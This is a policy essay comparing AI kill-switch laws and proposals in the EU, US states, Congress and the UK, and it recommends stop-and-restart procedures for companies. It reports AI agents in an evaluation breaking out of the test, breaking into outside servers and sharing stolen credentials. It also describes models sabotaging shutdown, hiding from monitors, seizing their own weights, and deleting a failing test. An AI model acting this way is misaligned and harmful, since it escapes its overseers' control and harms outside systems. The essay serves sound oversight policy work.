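The Act would probably not have applied to OpenAI's ExploitGym runs, because it excludes most research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, but a recall removes the model from the market and does not necessarily stop a copy running inside the company.

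California's SB 1047 would have gone further. Before training a model that cost more than $100 million, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and every model derived from it, as long as the developer controlled them. The developer would also have had to describe in advance when it would order a full shutdown, and to consider whether one might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

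Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly restrains the government. If the state restricts people's lawful use of their own computing resources, the restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. A Montana agency that ordered an AI shutdown might have to defend the order under this test, though the Act does not bind the federal government. The bill originally required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable it and return to human control. The enacted version requires only a risk management policy that takes recognised standards into account, so a company could comply without having a tested way to shut the AI down.

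### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a federal bill on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in. Lieu's office describes it as a law for the most powerful AI systems in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The details below come from a July 13 print of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

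The bill covers systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, at US cloud prices. The company must offer the system to others and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would write rules requiring these companies to maintain the ability to do four things:

- stop inference (running the model);
- end users' access to the system;
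- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

The bill does not define "shut down" or mention training, saved checkpoints or derived models. SB 1047's definition was better because it covered training and derived models. Leaving out checkpoints matters too, because OpenAI took longest to find and stop a forgotten checkpoint in July 2026.

When writing the rules, DHS would also have to consider milder measures, though it could leave them out of the final version. Companies could be required to slow the model, limit access or computing power, disable one capability, suspend the system, or move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. The last option is especially useful for services that cannot simply stop.

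DHS could issue an emergency order only after deciding, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
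- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by subverting a monitor or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

Concealment or loss of control would be enough for the government to act, even if no one had died. But it could not act on a prediction, even a strong one. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That power could prevent an accident, but officials would have to rely on a forecast that the company might reasonably dispute.

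The company would have to carry out an order as soon as practicable. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the automatic record of what the system did), notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would then verify compliance by audit, inspection or forensic review. Preserving this material keeps the evidence, but someone would also need the weights to restart the model, so the weights should go into restricted storage.

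A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider. DHS would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would remain in force throughout, so a mistaken one could last a week. That is reasonable when an agent is attacking other systems, because a week's delay would make the order useless. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

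Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the system, so either maximum fine would exceed that. A company earning $50 billion a year makes about $137 million a day and could pay the larger fine with 15% of its revenue. For a company that size, the government's power to seek a court order may matter more than the fines.

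### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

The break-in that led to the bill might not count as a covered incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the definition excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents were taking part in an internal evaluation, and one of the models was unreleased, so the company was not offering it to others.

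DHS could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also related to products that OpenAI sold. But lawyers could dispute this for weeks. A clearer definition would exclude harmless behaviour inside a test and include any unauthorised action that reached a system outside it.

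Another weakness is that a company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If OpenAI had become aware on July 19, it could have waited until August 3, three weeks after the break-in ended. DHS could act sooner if it learned of the incident another way, but it would be safer to require a short first notice within hours, followed by a full report.

### Testing, bypass and lifting an order

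The bill sets no criteria for testing the shutdown capability. The audit comes only after a company has confirmed that it carried out an order, so the first full test might be a real emergency. The bill also does not restrict bypasses. A company could take its stop service offline for a week of repairs without telling anyone, although DHS might argue that the company had failed to "maintain" the capability.

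The bill also sets no expiry date for orders and doesn't specify what the company must prove before it can restart the model. The company's only options are to ask DHS to reconsider or to go to court.

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered the undamaged unit 1, which was off for refuelling, to stay shut. It did not restart until October 1985. A reactor can still be useful after six years, but a long suspension could amount to a permanent ban for an AI model, which might be obsolete after a year.

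DHS could fill some of these gaps in its rules, due 90 days after enactment, or in voluntary standards due after 180 days. On that timetable, companies could have to build the capability three months before they saw the standards. Congress could instead add three requirements to the bill:

- A company must test the whole stop at least once a year in front of an outside observer, and after any major change.
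- It must report any period when the stop is unavailable and use a compensating measure in the meantime.
- Every order must state the conditions for lifting it and expire after, say, 14 days unless DHS renews it with current evidence.

### British proposals

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring data centres under cybersecurity regulation for the first time. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* puts the threshold at 1 megawatt of capacity, or 10 megawatts if a company uses the centre only for its own computing. The bill does not create an AI kill switch, but members of both houses of Parliament have tried to add one.

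In the House of Commons, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would let the government shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk (Computer Weekly, *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*). Data-centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. After an incident, they would have to reduce the risk and set up monitoring before resuming. The government would give as much notice as possible, so that operators could challenge a shutdown in the High Court.

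Sobel's proposal is stronger than the American bill on testing and restart. The notice is harder to justify in an emergency, because allowing enough time for a court challenge also gives an agent time to do more damage. A better rule would let the government stop the system first and guarantee a hearing within a day or two.

The Commons finished its work on the bill on June 16, 2026. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones then proposed an emergency power to shut down AI models. The government rejected the idea on September 11, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026).

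### The duties compared

The table compares the laws and proposals with nuclear practice. "None" means that the main provisions on shutdown set no specific requirement.

| Law or proposal | Initiation | Graded action | Override or bypass | Testing | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear practice, for reference | Automatic signals and a manual control for the whole action | Nonessential lines close automatically; operators may close essential ones remotely | One signal at a time, with an alarm and a physical restriction | Periodic tests of sensors, logic and valves | A reset moves nothing; operators reopen lines one at a time |
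| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | That person may reject one output or stop the system | The person may override an output; no rule on blocking the stop | No periodic test of the stop | None |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer, under conditions it set in advance | None, but the developer had to consider disruption to infrastructure | None | Yearly outside audit of compliance, but no specific shutdown test | None |
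| Montana Right to Compute Act | None | None | None | None | None |
| US AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | The company, or DHS after a covered incident | DHS must consider it for the rules; orders must be proportionate | None | None before an order; an audit afterwards | None |
| Sobel's UK amendment (proposed) | The government | It may shut down an AI system or a whole data centre | None | Regular emergency exercises | Risk reduction and monitoring first |

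All the laws and proposals are weakest on bypass, where someone disables the stop before it is needed. A company could meet every duty in the table and still have its stop switched off in an emergency. Legislators naturally focus on the moment someone presses the button. At Millstone 2, operators had created the danger weeks earlier by blocking the isolation signals.

### Where the proposals stand

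As of November 26, 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, now numbered H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. If it does not pass by then, he will have to reintroduce it. He would be in a stronger position then, because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-ranking leadership post in November and will control the House from January.

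The idea has some Republican support too. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Republican congressman Brett Guthrie backed a kill-switch requirement at an October 8 event with Lieu. Both men opposed slowing AI development, and they may favor a kill switch because it leaves companies free to build new models.

States are acting on their own. In September, Oregon's governor ordered officials to develop safeguards for the state's AI purchases and to consider requiring a kill switch for certain systems. A state can set purchasing rules without passing a new law on AI companies, but those rules cover only the systems it buys.

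Britain's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2025) had Lords committee sittings on September 1 and 3. On October 19 the government proposed its own amendment on AI, which aims to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Further regulations and consultation with industry would follow. ComplianceHub (2026) expected the bill to become law in late 2026 but its main duties to take effect only around 2028.

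### Why a company might wait too long

A company that runs a dangerous model receives all the income from it but bears only part of the harm. Suppose one more day of operation earns $10 million and carries a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the company $200 million and other people $5 billion. The company's expected loss is $2 million, so it gains by continuing, but the total expected loss is $52 million, more than five times what the company earns.

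Liability could reduce this difference by making the company pay for other people's losses, but only up to what it can afford, and court cases take years. Companies also care about their reputations and may stop without an order. OpenAI did so when it shut down the model behind the Hugging Face break-in, but only after the harm. A public power to order a shutdown is most useful when a company disputes the danger or expects that stopping would help a competitor.

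The government may also have information that the company lacks. An intelligence agency might discover that an AI agent is attacking a foreign power station while the company sees only ordinary traffic. Clement-Jones argues that British security services and regulators have no specific legal power to compel a shutdown in such a case.

Without such a power, officials may use laws written for other purposes. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports that the sponsors of the American bill noted that the Department of Commerce had used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they are a poor way to stop a model that is misbehaving on its developer's own servers. This weakens the argument, which opponents of the bill could make, that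 the government already had enough power.

### Misuse of a public power

A government could use a shutdown power to punish a company it disliked or to cut off a service that its critics used. The AI Kill Switch Act gives officials considerable room to do this because its definition of loss of control has no minimum level of harm, and AI systems often pursue goals their developers did not intend. An agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program might meet that definition.

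The requirement for a proportionate response and the right to go to court provide some protection. DHS would also have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline. A stronger version would require a risk of serious harm for every type of incident, a published summary of the reasons, and a court hearing within a few days.

Similar concerns have arisen in Britain. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* warns that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill gives more power to the government than to those who scrutinise it. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) criticises the October amendment because it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. These are good reasons to limit the powers, but they apply less to a short emergency stop that a court must review than to open-ended inspection powers.

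### Harm to services that depend on the model

A shutdown order from the government could interrupt service to hospitals, banks and other users who have done nothing wrong. Under the American bill, DHS must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but the emergency section requires only that an order be proportionate. Users would be notified where practicable, and only the AI company could ask DHS to reconsider.

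DHS should therefore have to name the smallest target that would end the danger, such as one model or one group of accounts. Essential users could register in advance, so that officials know whom a shutdown would affect, and keep a tested backup. These steps will not prevent every loss. A model that is attacking the power grid should be shut down even if a hospital uses it for paperwork.

### False confidence

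Critics argue that a kill switch could not keep up with a fast-moving danger. The news site Arab48's *بريطانيا ترفض مقترح "زرّ إيقاف" للذكاء الاصطناعي في حالات الطوارئ* (2026) reports that some attacks by AI agents came to light only months later, after most of the damage had happened. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agrees that kill switches have limits but thinks it is better to have them.

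Kokotajlo is right if the switch does not replace other protections. The switch could do harm if a company used it to justify releasing a model it would otherwise have withheld. Legislators can reduce that risk by requiring companies to publish test results, including how long the slowest shutdown took and anything that kept running. A company that needs three hours to find its last agent will then struggle to present its switch as a complete solution.

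A government order is too slow for many attacks. In July 2026, agents shared stolen credentials 26 minutes after obtaining them, and three government departments would struggle to consult one another in that time. The government's power to order a shutdown works better as a backup when an incident lasts days or a company refuses to act.

### Models and suppliers abroad

The British government's main objection is that blocking a model in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. Kokotajlo similarly argues in TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that an emergency switch in one country would do little to protect that country from systems created in the United States. He would rather Britain press the US for rules that slow development.

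That is a good reason not to rely on a national switch, but a weak reason to go without one. If an agent is attacking British hospitals from a data centre near London, shutting it down there could end the attack. Copies abroad might resume it, but moving there takes time and gives defenders a chance to block them. The switch would do almost nothing against a model that runs entirely overseas.

Reliance on foreign suppliers creates a second problem. In *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, Kelly (2026) reports that the chief executive of a British cloud company thinks firms also need to depend less on foreign technology. His company would benefit if they did, but the concern is reasonable because, under the American bill, an order from Washington could cut off British customers, who would have no right to appeal.

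The Commons voted 255 to 77 against making the government publish a strategy on this dependence, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Critical services can still protect themselves by arranging a backup supplier, preferably in a different country. Governments could help those services switch in time by agreeing to warn each other before a shutdown, or immediately after an urgent one.

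### One person to stop, two to resume

Whatever the law requires, the company's own staff will usually be the first people able to act. Any one qualified person should be able to order a stop, and at least two should have to agree before the system resumes.

The reason is the same as for voting logic. Suppose three people are on duty, and each has a 70% chance of recognising a dangerous event and acting on it. If any one of them can stop the system, it stops about 97% of the time. If two must agree, that falls to about 78%. Now suppose each person reviewing a restart has a 20% chance of approving an unsafe one. If either of two reviewers can approve a restart, an unsafe one gets through 36% of the time. If both must approve it, that falls to 4%.

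These figures apply to people who judge independently, so at least one reviewer should come from outside the team and look at the original evidence instead of the team's summary.

| Decision | Who may make it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one run | Anyone working on it, or any on-call engineer | None; the team reviews the pause afterwards |
| Stop a model or an evaluation | Any trained person on call in research, security or operations | No approval; that person informs the incident lead immediately |
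| Stop every agent | The incident lead or a deputy, acting alone | A confirmation showing which services will stop |
| Resume one workload | Two approvers, at least one from outside the team | Both have seen the restart evidence |
| Resume after a government order | The same two approvers | The authority has also released the order in writing |

"Qualified" should mean that the person has completed a drill in the past year and can use the control without help. Seniority is a poor substitute, since a vice-president may never have opened the stop page. The company should have enough qualified people to cover nights, holidays and illness, and each should have working credentials before going on duty.

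The rule must apply to executives as well. A chief executive who can order a restart alone could bypass the second approval to protect a product launch. An executive who disagrees with a stop can call the two approvers together quickly, but the system stays off until both agree to restart it. If they cannot agree, a safety committee of the board could decide by a fixed deadline.

People also need protection from the consequences of a mistaken stop. An engineer who expects to lose a bonus for delaying a training run will wait for more evidence, which delays the stop just as requiring a second vote would. The company should put in writing that nobody will be penalized for a stop made in good faith. It should also record how often people use the control. If a company runs thousands of risky evaluations and nobody stops one all year, managers should find out whether staff feel able to.

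Some services are dangerous to leave off, so waiting for two approvals to restore them could do harm. In an emergency, nuclear regulation lets one licensed senior operator approve a departure from a plant's licence conditions if public safety immediately requires it and no permitted action would be adequate. An AI company could likewise let the incident lead alone restore an earlier model for one essential customer while the suspect model stays off. A second person would review the decision within an hour.

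A company also needs someone who can receive a government order at any hour and act on it. That person should verify the order by calling a number already on file, because a forged order would be an easy way to cause an outage. Staff can pause internal experiments while they check the order. For a service with customers, it is usually worth taking a few minutes to check before shutting it down.

The platform should keep a government order separate from the company's own stops, as it does with stops from different teams, so that lifting one leaves the other in force.
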